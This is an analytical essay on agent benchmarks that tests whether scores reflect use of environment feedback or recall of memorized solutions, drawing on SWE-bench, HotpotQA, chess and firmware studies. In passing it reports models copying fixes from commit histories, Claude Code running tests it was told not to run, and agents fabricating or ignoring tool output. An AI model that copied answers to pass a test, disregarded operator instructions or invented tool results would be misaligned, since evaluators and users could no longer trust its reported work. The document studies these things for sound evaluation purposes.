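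The last two tests added a hint to the task about where the object was. When the hint was false, GiGPO-7B went to the named place first in every game and solved 36 fewer games than normal, a drop of 26.9 percentage points. Following the hint at first is reasonable, but a good searcher that found nothing there would have lost only a step or two of the 50 allowed before looking elsewhere. The size of the drop suggests that the agent often failed to resume its search.

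### Weighing the ALFWorld result

Patrol uses what it finds at each stop to decide whether to keep searching, so it is not strictly open-loop, although Chen and Chen describe ALFWorld as solvable open-loop. This one piece of information matters a great deal. With decoys in the list, the version that reads the list in effect gets a "yes" at every stop, and it solved only 18.7% of the games.

A strictly open-loop script might do better than that. Because failed actions change nothing in ALFWorld, it could try to take the object at every stop without checking whether it is there, and then run the fixed ending. But each closed cabinet would take three steps (go to it, open it, try to take the object), so the script could try only about 15 cabinets within the 50-step limit. It would also have to guess the number in the object's name, such as the 1 in "bowl 1". Chen and Chen did not report a score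 for such a script, so the best open-loop score on ALFWorld is unknown.

Patrol's ranking also works only because ALFWorld's rooms resemble each other. If objects were equally likely to be anywhere, the training counts would be useless and Patrol would have to search at random.

The results for language models come from small, older-generation models that had practiced this game with the list provided, and each model played every test game only once. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a much larger model without that practice would behave. Other researchers have withheld observations from larger models or given them a meaningless task. Simply removing the list isn't an informative test either. Without it, no agent in the study solved any game, partly because the agents got names wrong, typing "coffee table 1" where the game expects "coffeetable 1".

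The agents may also have failed some of these tests because they had never seen an empty observation, a decoy or a false hint in training. Chen and Chen acknowledge this and suggest training an agent on the altered games as a comparison. If that agent learned to retry failed actions, the problem would be a lack of practice rather than an inability to read the message. The distinction matters less for predicting how the existing agents will behave on other tasks, because real tools also fail and these agents mostly don't retry.

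### From the benchmark to the agent

According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), the simplest script, an agent that stops immediately, passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench and 6% of the retail tasks. In some of these tasks, the customer asks for a refund that the rules forbid, and the test checks only that the database has not changed. This script is open-loop, so feedback can add at most 62 percentage points to the best achievable score on the airline tasks.

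Patrol solved every unseen game using only one yes-or-no fact per stop, so observing more can't raise the best possible success rate on those games. A high ALFWorld score therefore can't show that an agent keeps track of what its actions did. We learn much less when a script does badly, because someone may still write a better one.

None of this shows how a particular agent works. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) demonstrates this with a language task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. A model that saw only the second sentence was right 70% of the time, because the way people had written those sentences gave the answer away. A model that saw both sentences was right 91% of the time, and it could have been using the same shortcut.

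To find out, the researchers chose examples that simple shortcuts could solve and rewrote the first sentence so that the correct answer changed. A model that ignored the first sentence would have kept its old answer and got all of these wrong. The full model got 75% to 90% right on seven of the eight kinds of change, and 42% on the other. It had learned to use the first sentence even though it often didn't need to. A broader follow-up, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), found that some models do rely on such shortcuts, depending on the task and the data.

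Simulated walking robots show the same gap in a closed-loop task. In *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023) moved each joint in a repeating wave computed in advance. With about a dozen adjustable numbers and no sensors, this did about as well on five tasks as agents trained with PPO, though not as well as those trained with SAC. The researchers then made one sensor always return zero or a large constant. The waves were unaffected, but the trained agents got worse because they had come to depend on a sensor that the task didn't require. When the researchers added noise to this sensor during training, SAC agents learned to ignore it.

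## What models can answer before they see the environment

Patrol's only prior information was how often household objects turn up in each kind of place. A language model is trained on a large part of the public internet, which includes the solutions to some benchmarks. To find out how much this helps, researchers use recall probes, in which they give a model the text of a task but no environment and check how much of the solution it can produce. SWE-bench suits these probes because the developers' fixes are public. Each of its tasks is built on an issue, a report of a bug or a missing feature.

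### Naming the faulty file

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models the name of a project and the text of an issue, and asked which file needed to change. The models saw no code or list of files. An answer was correct if it exactly matched the path of a file the developers had changed. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the models were right 60% to 76% of the time, and OpenAI's o3 did best.

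Instance recall could explain this, but so could familiarity with the project or clues in the issue. For example, the sample code in an issue about scikit-learn's RidgeClassifierCV class imports `linear_model`, which is the name of the folder that contains the class. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier manual check that found the solution itself in the issue text or comments for about a third of successful patches.

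The researchers tried to separate these explanations by comparing sets of tasks, then repeating the comparison without issues that contained file paths or import statements. The table shows how often o3 named a correct file, in percent.

| Tasks | All issues | No paths or imports in the issue |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76 | 70 |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 69 | 63 |
| Newer issues, same projects | 59 | 50 |
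| Popular projects outside SWE-bench | 55 | 47 |

The paper's summary gives 53% as the best result on projects outside the benchmark, but its chart shows 55% for o3 and 56% for Claude 4 Opus. Either way, o3 found more than half of the files in those projects, so clues and general knowledge probably account for much of the 76%.

o3 did 17 points worse on newer issues from the same projects. This suggests that it recalled specific benchmark issues, because familiarity with the projects should have helped about equally on both sets. But the drop could also reflect outdated knowledge, since projects add and move files. The models may also have remembered some of the newer issues, which mostly postdate the benchmark but not necessarily the models' training. The gap between Verified and the other SWE-bench tasks is harder to interpret, because engineers chose the Verified tasks partly for their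 clear descriptions.

### What a list of files changes

Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan published a similar comparison in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (December 2025). They tested Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified and two other collections. BeetleBox supplied 500 issues from five other Python projects, including Ansible and LangChain. SWE-rebench, which adds new issues regularly, supplied 109 from January 2025 and 50 from September 2025. The models received either the issue alone or the issue and a list of the project's file paths. The table shows the percentage of issues for which Claude 3.5 named all the files that the real fix changed, or at least one of them.

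| Tasks | Issue only, all files | Issue only, at least one | With file list, all files | With file list, at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 65.0 | 72.8 | 76.0 | 83.6 |
| BeetleBox | 12.2 | 43.0 | 21.0 | 68.6 |
| SWE-rebench, January | 17.4 | 34.9 | 43.1 | 87.2 |
| SWE-rebench, September | 12.0 | 34.0 | 28.0 | 74.0 |

The researchers stress the first column, where Claude 3.5 did more than five times as well on SWE-bench Verified as on BeetleBox. I expect memory explains only part of that gap.

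The two measures are the same when a fix changes only one file. They are close on Verified and far apart on the other sets, which suggests that fixes in the other sets tend to change more files. The gap is 72.8% to 43.0% when counting issues with at least one correct file.

The file list made the largest difference on the January issues, where it raised the share with at least one correct file from 34.9% to 87.2%, slightly above the result on Verified. Without the list, Claude 3.5 did worse on these issues mainly because it didn't know the file names, so much of its advantage on Verified may come from knowing how the projects are laid out. An agent in a real run can get the same information by listing the directory.

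### Reproducing the code

After finding the right file, the agent still has to work out what to change and write code that passes the tests, so these probes cannot show that models solve whole tasks from memory.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether models remembered the code itself. They deleted the functions that the real fix had changed and asked the model to write them again, given the issue, the function names and the rest of the file. They measured what share of the five-token sequences in the answer also occurred in the real code, where a token is a word or part of a word. Claude 4 Opus had the highest overlap, with 34.9% on Verified, 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects and 13.9% on outside projects.

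Familiarity with a project's style should also help with its newer issues, so this drop is better evidence that the model remembers particular code. But the model may not remember that code as the answer to a test item. Once developers merge a fix, a model can learn it from any later copy of the project.

In another test, the models saw only the lines before each changed passage, without the issue. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of the Verified tasks, and o3-mini in 11.7%. The researchers ran this test only on Verified, so we don't know how often a model would match such passages by guessing.

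### Disguising a familiar project

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested newer models by revealing each Verified issue piece by piece. Human reviewers checked whether the answers contained details that the prompt had not yet given. Every model gave such details on more than 65% of the tasks, but this includes cases where a model only named an affected file or function, which familiarity with the project could explain. On more than 18% of the tasks, the models recalled parts of the actual fix or its tests.

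The researchers then disguised the repositories by renaming files, functions and classes, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. They also reordered definitions, reworded the issue and rewrote the code around the bug without fixing it. Agents then worked on the tasks in the disguised repositories. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Model | Original | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
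| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8 | 66.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 35.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 36.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7 | 42.3 |

Gemini's drop is the largest, but the researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall. All four models still solved at least about three quarters as many tasks as before. They made up for the unfamiliar names by exploring the repository more. DeepSeek's average number of actions rose from 46 to 100, and over 80% of the extra actions were exploration.

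To check whether the disguise itself made the tasks harder, Chen and colleagues applied it to 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 17.3% with or without it, which suggests that the disguise added little difficulty, but that is only 19 tasks, so the test could easily have missed a small effect. The disguise also hides the project as well as the solution, so the drops on Verified could reflect instance recall, familiarity with the project, or both.

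### The dispute over SWE-bench Verified

On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned three other models about each task over 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the real fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. GPT-5 had access to the fix and could have revealed it, so another model checked the strongest cases for leaks. OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks affected, so the result shows that recall happens but not how often.

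Recall matters most when the hidden tests require something the agent cannot discover. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which is not named in the issue. An agent could read the whole repository and fix the bug, but still fail because it gave the function a different name. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently and found overly specific tests in 35.5% of them.

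The benchmark's maintainers have been less concerned. In April 2026, its co-creator Ofir Press wrote on Hacker News that Verified was saturated, with a top score of 93.9%, and pointed to newer benchmarks. In June, Press (2026) rejected the charge of contamination on the grounds that scores had started near 0%. That argument is reasonable for the models of 2023, which had probably seen much of the same code, but it has little bearing on models trained after the benchmark became popular.

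Anthropic continued to report scores but checked them for memorization. For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, a model estimated how likely each solution was to have come from memory. Removing the suspicious problems, 8% to 15% of the total at one threshold, narrowed Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. A check for copied code and comments can still miss cases where a model remembers only where the bug is.

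### Fixing code without running it

Some coding agents do nearly as well when they cannot run the code. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told agents not to run tests or project scripts, and did not install the software the projects depend on. The agents could still search and read files. On 100 Verified tasks, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 solved 64, compared with 67 when it could run anything. For Codex with GPT-5.2 the counts were 73 and 75, and for OpenCode with the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-32B they were 13 and 14.

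Claude Code sometimes ran tests despite being told not to, but it still solved 63 tasks when the researchers blocked the test commands. None of the differences was statistically significant, though with 100 tasks the study could have missed a benefit of several points. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) cites a separate experiment in which prompting agents to write more or fewer tests changed success rates by at most 2.6 points.

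One reason may be that the agents' own tests were poor guides. Among the failures of Claude Code and Codex, 81% to 100% had passed the tests the agent chose to run.

Recall is another possible reason. Lin and colleagues give two arguments against it, but neither rules it out. The first is that agents rarely wrote the same patch with and without execution (24% of cases for Claude Code and 1% for Codex). However, a model can remember what a fix does and word the code differently each time. The second is that Qwen's training data ended before Verified came out, but Verified is a selection from a 2023 benchmark, and the fixes are even older.

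The experiment removed only one kind of feedback. The agents still observed the environment by reading the code they were fixing.

### Answering research questions without searching

In a closed-book test, a model answers research questions without search tools. *LiveBrowseComp* (May 2026) reports such tests for six models on four benchmarks. A question counted as solved if any of four attempts was right. Scores ranged from 20.4% to 62.0%. Kimi K2.6 had the highest score, on BrowseComp-ZH, a set of Chinese web-research questions.

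BrowseComp questions are meant to require long browsing. MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of them without tools and 73.0% with tools. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 20.4% without tools and 69.8% with them. The two models' scores with tools are close, but searching added 49.4 points for DeepSeek and 28.5 for MiniMax.

Closed-book scores vary a lot with the model and the prompt. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) found that its model had no usable knowledge of the answers on BrowseComp+, a related set. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) tested two models on 3,869 questions without retrieval. DeepSeek answered 36.65% correctly and Qwen3-32B answered 18.58%. Because DeepSeek's closed-book run was open-loop, feedback can raise the best achievable score on those questions by at most about 63 percentage points.

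The paper treats DeepSeek's high score as a sign of contamination. The score could equally reflect broad knowledge, since a model can know a fact without having seen the test question.

### Fresh and private tasks

The simplest remedy is to use tasks newer than the model's training data. Each of the 335 questions in *LiveBrowseComp* depends on an obscure fact from the 90 days before the benchmark was built. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, 11 models scored 28% to 43%, compared with 51% to 77% on BrowseComp. People solved about 30% of the questions in each set, so the new questions are probably not much harder to research.

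Private tasks work by keeping the solutions out of the training data. According to the software company Tessl, SWE-bench Pro has 1,865 tasks, some of them in held-out or commercial codebases. OpenAI recommended its public part in February 2026 after finding fewer and milder signs of recall there. The best success rate on that part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* because about 30% of the tasks were broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. Keeping solutions out of the training data would not have prevented this, because those models found the answers in the environment.

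A third remedy is to remove questions that models can already answer. *RECON* (2026), a test of reasoning over long documents, drops any question that at least two of three models answer correctly without the documents. This removes some questions that can be answered from general knowledge as well as those that can be answered by instance recall, but a later model may still answer some of the remaining questions without the documents.

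| Remedy | Instance recall | Familiarity with the project | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| New issues in well-known projects | Removed | Mostly kept | Kept |
| Issues in private projects | Removed if nothing leaks | Removed if nothing leaks | Kept |
| Disguised projects | Reduced | Reduced | Mostly kept |
| Closed-book filter | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced |

A model cannot recall a fix written after its training ended. But if the fix is for Django, the model can still use what it learned in training about how Django organizes its code and what its bugs tend to look like. A private project removes that advantage, but not what the model learned about Python, common libraries and the usual way to track down an error. The protection from new or private tasks also weakens over time. A new task is new only to models trained before it appeared, and testing a commercial model on a private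 task usually means sending the task to the company that runs the model.

An agent can also solve a new task by routine, using only general knowledge. For example, it could fix a new dependency error by reinstalling the usual packages without reading the error message. Splitting tasks by date would not reveal this.

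## Withholding observations during a run

The most direct way to test whether an agent needs its observations is to withhold them. In a no-feedback condition, the agent runs in the same loop with the same prompt, but the environment returns nothing informative. Any tasks the agent still solves must be due to instance recall, general knowledge, luck, or a side channel left open. The surviving share is the score without feedback divided by the normal score.

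An agent may still get feedback through other channels when an observation is withheld. In a small experiment in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026), researchers hid an error message that a command had already produced. In all nine cases the agent ran another command and got the same error, so hiding the message only delayed the feedback by a step. This never happened when the message stayed visible. GiGPO-7B kept 81% of its ALFWorld score when Chen and Chen emptied every observation, but it still had the list of permitted actions.

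### The same loop with different search results

*Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares three versions of one search agent. The agent has eight steps and can search a Wikipedia-like collection, look something up on a page, or finish with an answer. The versions use the same prompt, tools and text-generation settings, and differ only in their search results. The clean version returns real evidence, the no-feedback version returns none, and the shuffled version returns paragraphs from the wrong pages.

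Keeping the agent loop while withholding observations matters because an ordinary closed-book test removes the observations and also changes the prompt, and either change could affect the score. By this looser comparison, PaLM-540B's closed-book score on HotpotQA in the ReAct experiments was 105% of its score with observations.

The HotpotQA scores below are F1 scores, which give partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one. The scores for FEVER, the fact-checking set, are accuracy. The last column shows the no-feedback score divided by the clean score.

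| Task | Model | Clean | No feedback | Shuffled | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 11.4 | 0.3 | 27% |
| HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 | 50% |
| HotpotQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 7% |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 | 80% |
| FEVER | Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 | 80% |
| FEVER | Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2 | 42.5 | 3.1 | 62% |

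The study appeared in June 2026, but all its models date from 2024. GPT-4o answered only 100 of the HotpotQA questions, while the other models answered 300, so its 80% could easily be off by several points.

### What the surviving share depends on

On HotpotQA, the surviving share ranges from 7% to 80% across models, so it can't depend on the task alone. However, no-feedback scores do give an upper bound on how much feedback can help with a task. GPT-4o scored 52.7 acting open-loop, with no informative observations, so feedback can add at most 47.3 points to the best score achievable without it on those 100 questions. Llama's 2.9 gives a limit of 97.1 points, which is correct but too loose to be useful. The most useful number for describing a task is therefore the highest no-feedback score any model has reached, which will tend to rise as models learn more.

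The surviving share also depends on the quality of the tools and on the scaffold. When the researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B a search tool that returned the right pages, its clean score rose from 44.8 to 54.9 and its no-feedback score barely moved. The share therefore fell from 50% to 41%, although the model's knowledge had not changed. When Qwen had to write a short plan before acting, its share was 35%, mainly because it did worse without feedback.

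Guessing inflates the share on some tasks. A FEVER answer is one of a few labels, so a model that knows nothing will still get a fair number right. HotpotQA answers are harder to guess because they are usually names or short phrases. This may be why both open models keep more of their score on FEVER.

Another weakness is that the surviving share compares only totals. Suppose an agent solves questions 1 to 4 with feedback. If it solves only questions 3 and 4 without feedback, its surviving share is 50%. If it solves only questions 5 and 6 instead, the share is still 50%, even though none of its original successes survived. Reporting results question by question avoids this problem.

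### Ignorance or refusal to guess

A low score without feedback can mean that the model can't recall the answer, or that it can but doesn't give it without evidence. For Qwen2.5-7B, the first explanation mostly applies. It got 60 of the 300 HotpotQA questions right in the no-feedback loop and 73 when Zhang and colleagues asked it the questions directly. For 220 of the questions, none of the three closed-book prompts they tried produced a correct answer.

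Llama-3.1-8B's score of 2.9 without feedback is suspiciously low, since the model is about the same size as Qwen2.5-7B and did nearly as well with clean evidence. Perhaps it kept searching until its steps ran out, or replied that it had found nothing. Counting the runs that ended without an answer and asking Llama the same questions directly would help settle this. Until then, its 7% is weak evidence that Llama needs feedback on these questions more than Qwen does.

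The distinction between refusing to guess and not knowing matters less to someone who wants to know how the agent will behave when a tool returns nothing. An agent that refuses to guess is no more useful than an ignorant one to a user who needs an answer, but it is much safer if the user would act on a wrong answer.

### When wrong evidence is worse than none

Every model did much worse with shuffled paragraphs than with no evidence at all. An agent that ignored its search results would score the same in all three versions, so the models do respond to what the search returns. GPT-4o's score dropped from 52.7 to 2.8, which means it lost nearly all the answers it could have given from memory. It used an average of 7.81 of its eight steps with shuffled paragraphs, which suggests that it often kept searching when it should have answered from memory.

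The shuffled paragraphs are an extreme case, so another test used wrong pages on closely related topics. Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.5 with these, still well below the 22.3 it scored with no evidence. Most of the harm came from bad evidence that persisted across searches. When only the first search went wrong and later searches returned real evidence, the model recovered to 39.1, or 87% of its clean score.

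In a separate test, corrupting only the first search result caused much of the damage to Qwen's performance that corrupting every result caused, while a single bad result hurt GPT-4o much less. This is somewhat hard to reconcile with Qwen's recovery to 39.1. The kind of wrong text may explain the difference.

The pattern also appears with calculator use. On 100 school-level math problems, Qwen2.5-7B got 83% right with a working calculator, 52% when it received no results, and 14% when the calculator's answers were off by roughly 10%.

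Warning the model that its tools might be unreliable raised scores by at most 5.7 points. Running each query twice and discarding the results unless they were similar raised Qwen's score by up to 5.9 points but lowered Llama's by up to 4.8. Discarding a result puts the agent back in the no-feedback condition, where Qwen can often answer but Llama hardly ever does. Qwen hedged more in the runs that failed, but still followed the misleading text.

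These wrong results mostly left the question unanswered. A tool result that contradicts something the model remembers is a different test.

### A chess test with the wrong prompt

*Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (Chai, Peng and Xiong, 2026) introduces XiangqiBench, a set of 119 Chinese chess endgames. In each, the agent plays Red and can force checkmate, but must do so against a strong engine. Twelve models played every endgame three times in each of two settings, for a total of 8,568 games. Newer models have since replaced the two strongest, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5.

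With the board in view, the agents opened with the engine's preferred move in 26.1% of games, compared with 3.3% for random legal moves. They won only 13.9% of the games they opened this way. Nearly all the positions come from a classical treatise, so the models may have read some of the solutions, but remembering the first move clearly didn't help much without the rest of the solution.

The agents could also test a line of play on a copy of the board, supplying the moves for both sides. When an agent then played the first move of a legal line it had tested, the engine's reply differed from the one the agent expected 49.3% of the time. If an agent had committed to its whole line in advance, then in many of these games its remaining moves would have been planned for a different position after the engine's first reply.

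In some positions, however, an agent doesn't need feedback. In one, both of Black's replies are forced. Qwen 3.7 Max worked out all five moves before playing, and the game followed them exactly. The engine also searches to a fixed depth on a single thread, so it should usually answer the same moves in the same way. An agent could win by replaying a remembered line, as the Brute did in Atari games.

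In the restricted setting, the agent saw the board only at the start. After that, it received only the moves, the captures, whether it was in check, and a count of the pieces. It could no longer ask for the board or a list of legal moves, or test lines of play on a copy of the board. The average success rate fell from 4.15% to 1.82%. Taken at face value, this means the agents won less than half as often because they could not see the board.

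But the two settings also had different prompts. The normal prompt described the position as an endgame and included an instruction to find a forced checkmate. The restricted setting used a generic prompt for blindfold chess, which described the standard opening position, so the board in the agent's instructions differed from the one in the first message it received. Of the first-turn moves that the game rejected in the restricted setting, 70.5% would have been legal only from the standard opening.

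Mistral Large 3 and MiniMax M2.5 forfeited 310 and 313 of their 357 restricted games, respectively, before making a legal move. They had just seen the board at that point, so withholding it later can't have caused those forfeits.

Chai and colleagues then ran a better comparison. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 the same endgame prompt in every version, changing only the parts about what the agent could see and do. They separately varied whether each message included the current board and legal moves, and whether the agent could use the query commands, including the one for testing lines. Each model had already won the test positions at least once. The table shows the percentage of games won.

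| Version | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Board and commands | 48.3 | 39.7 |
| Board only | 33.3 | 25.4 |
| Commands only | 35.0 | 34.9 |
| Neither | 41.7 | 38.1 |
| Original restricted setting | 20.0 | 9.5 |

With the prompt fixed, removing both the board and the commands lowered Gemini's score by 6.7 points and GPT-5.5's by only 1.6, and neither drop was statistically distinguishable from zero. Most of the original drop must have had other causes.

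The prompt change is the obvious explanation for the improvement, but a bug fix may also account for part of it. In the original games, a bug made every message report that nobody was in check. The researchers fixed this for the later comparison. An agent that can't see the board depends heavily on such messages.

It is also odd that removing only the board or only the commands seemed to hurt more than removing both. This may well be noise, since there were only about 60 games per version and Gemini's results varied a lot from game to game. In the main test, it won at least one game on 46 positions but all three on only 7 of them.

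Even the cleaner comparison does not show that these agents can play without feedback. They still received every move their opponent made, and the starting board and the moves together determine the current board exactly. The restricted setting therefore made the agents track the board themselves but withheld almost no information. A no-feedback condition would also hide the opponent's moves.

### Writing firmware with less feedback

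Firmware is the software built into a device, such as the program that switches a pump on when a tank runs low. García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development*, gave seven models five firmware tasks with four levels of feedback. Each model tried every combination three times, for a total of 420 runs. The levels were:

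- **Blind:** the agent submits once, without the tools for testing its work.
- **Own tests:** the agent can build, test and run its program, but still submits only once.
- **Pass or fail:** the agent can resubmit, and learns each time whether it passed.
- **Detailed errors:** the agent can resubmit, and also learns what went wrong.

The table shows how many of the 15 runs passed at each level.

| Model | Blind | Own tests | Pass or fail | Detailed errors |
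|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 14 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 10 | 8 | 12 | 11 |
| qwen3.5-27B | 8 | 9 | 9 | 12 |
| qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 4 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| qwen3.5-9B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| qwen3.5-4B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| qwen3.5-2B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All models, out of 105 | 37 | 39 | 48 | 56 |

When the models could test their own work, they passed only two more times in 105 runs. This resembles the result for coding agents that did nearly as well when they couldn't run the code. More testing didn't mean better results, either. On average, qwen3.5-9B ran its own tests 38.5 times per task and passed twice, while gpt-5.4 ran its own 2.6 times and passed 14 times.

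The task descriptions help to explain this. The description of the simplest task specifies that the pump must start when the level is below 30, stop when it is above 80, and otherwise stay as it is. The finished program has to respond to its sensors, but a good enough programmer can write it without any feedback. Testing mostly reveals the agent's own mistakes, and gpt-5.4 made few.

The weaker models gained more from the last two levels, most clearly qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which went from 4 passes to 10. But those levels give more information and also allow repeated submissions, and extra attempts alone can raise a score. Giving the agent several attempts and no replies would separate the effect of the information from the effect of the extra attempts.

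The samples are also small. García-Carrasco and colleagues calculate that with 15 runs per level, the smallest difference they could reliably detect is about 44 to 49 percentage points. Even the rise from 4 passes to 10 is below that, at 40 points.

### Removing images and error messages

AsgardBench, the household benchmark in which a mug may start out dirty, normally gives the agent two kinds of feedback. The agent sees images of the room from before and after its last action, and a list of its past actions with each marked as a success or a failure. Tupini and colleagues removed each kind separately and then both together. They also replaced the plain failure mark with a reason, such as that the mug must be in the sink before the agent can clean it.

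The table shows success rates in percent for four of the models. "Marks" stands for the success and failure marks.

| Feedback | Kimi-K2.5 | Qwen3-VL-235B | GPT-4o | Llama-4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images and marks | 68.8 | 32.4 | 23.4 | 5.8 |
| Images only | 55.2 | 26.9 | 21.3 | 7.2 |
| Marks only | 21.9 | 13.9 | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| Neither | 14.2 | 8.3 | 0.0 | 4.6 |
| Images and reasons | 66.4 | 35.2 | 41.2 | 11.1 |
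| Reasons only | 41.4 | 38.3 | 8.6 | 9.5 |

In the "neither" row, the agent gets no feedback at all. It still has the simulated world's rules and a list of the objects in the room, but it can't tell whether a mug is dirty or whether its last action worked. Kimi keeps 21% of its normal score and GPT-4o keeps none, whereas GPT-4o kept 80% on HotpotQA. Since the model is roughly the same on both tasks, a gap this large is good evidence that AsgardBench depends more on feedback than HotpotQA does.

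Only images were withheld from the three strongest models. Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 76.5% to 36.1%, Gemini 3 Pro's from 72.5% to 35.2%, and GPT-5.2's from 71.3% to 25.0%. All three models are about a year old. Their remaining successes did not all come from memory, because they still received marks showing whether each action had succeeded. An agent without images can learn that a plate is dirty by trying to put food on it and failing.

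Reasons for failures are even more informative. Qwen3-VL scored 38.3% with reasons but no images, compared with its normal 32.4% with images and marks. Tupini and colleagues write that reasons improved every model's results, but Kimi's score with images fell from 68.8% to 66.4% when reasons were added. Reasons make the images less necessary, but an agent that relies on reasons is still using feedback.

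Llama-4 Maverick kept 79% of its normal score without either kind of feedback, the highest share of the four models. But its normal score was only 5.8%, or about six tasks out of 108, so that share means little.

An agent might solve some of these tasks without feedback by washing every dish just in case. AsgardBench discourages this by limiting the agent to twice as many steps as a known solution, or 20 steps if that is more.

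The prompt may also be a confound here, because the standard version includes an instruction to describe what the model sees in the images. Without images, the experimenter must either change the prompt or leave in an instruction the model can't follow.

### Newer models

*SimuVerity* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) tested agents on building models in Simulink, a program for simulating engineering systems such as motors and batteries. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 42.86 out of 100 on all 101 tasks. On ten tasks it normally did well, turning off feedback from the simulations cut its score from 78.46 to 7.88, or 10% of the original.

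Part of this drop came from runs in which the agent produced no usable file. It produced one in every run with feedback but in only 53.33% of runs without it. If missing files scored zero, the usable ones averaged only about 15, so the agent also built much worse models.

Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, is the newest model in any of these tests. *Inhabitant* (Zhang, Liu and Xiao, 2026) had it control a simulated human body doing household tasks, such as picking up a toy and throwing it into a basket. The agent writes instructions for a short movement, including where a hand or foot should be at a given moment, and a separate program generates the movement. Normally the agent can look at pictures of the result, measure distances, and try again before accepting the movement. It also learns after each try whether the whole task is complete. Zhang, Liu and Xiao removed parts of this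 feedback loop on 20 tasks.

| What the agent could do | Tasks solved out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Use all feedback and retry movements | 19 |
| No measurements | 17 |
| No notice that the task is complete | 17 |
| Pictures only | 14 |
| All feedback, but every movement is final | 15 |
| Write every movement in advance | 0 |

Each task ran only once, so a difference of two tasks could easily be chance. The result of zero is much harder to attribute to chance. The program that generates the movements doesn't follow instructions exactly, and a hand that stops too far from a toy can't pick it up. The agent can't use general knowledge of how people pick things up to predict where this particular hand will stop.

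The last row does not isolate the effect of removing feedback, because the agent also had to write its whole plan at once. It averaged two calls to the language model per task instead of 47, so it had much less opportunity to think. Planning ahead can still work on some tasks, despite the zero. An adapted version of an existing system, which makes a single plan and receives no feedback, solved 5 of the benchmark's 75 tasks with Claude Opus 5.5. All five tasks, such as kicking or throwing something, had forgiving targets.

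## Returning false or failed tool results

Returning a false tool result can show where an agent's answer came from, while withholding the result shows how well the agent does without it. Suppose a model learned in training that a share costs about $180, but the price tool returns $247.83. An agent that answers $247.83 took the price from the tool, and one that answers $180 probably took it from memory. If the tool had returned $180, the agent would give the same answer from either source.

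This example comes from *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026), a benchmark from July 2026 with 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 trap tasks, the agent needs a tool, and the tool returns a value the model is unlikely to guess. The other 250 are controls, such as explaining how dollar-cost averaging works, which the agent should answer without a tool. There are four failure labels:

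- **Tool skip:** the agent doesn't make a valid call to the tool it needs.
- **Result ignored:** the agent calls the tool, but its answer doesn't reflect the result.
- **Fabricated output:** the agent calls the tool, but adds details that the tool didn't return.
- **Unnecessary tool use:** the agent calls a tool on a control task.

A rule-based program and two language models vote on the label for each answer. Of the 19 models Soni compared, Grok-4.3 did best, with clean tool use on 86.33% of the traps. Most of its failures came from skipping the tool, which it did on 11.80% of the traps. It ignored the result on 1.74% and fabricated output on 0.13%. When it called the right tool, it ignored the result only about 2% of the time.

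All but one of the models skipped tools more often than they ignored results. The exception, Llama-3.1-8B, ignored 30.43% of results and skipped 20.64% of calls. It is odd that it skipped so many calls it needed, since it also called a tool on 98.39% of the controls. This may be because the judges also count it as a skip when an agent calls the wrong tool, refuses to answer, or writes out a call that the system never executes.

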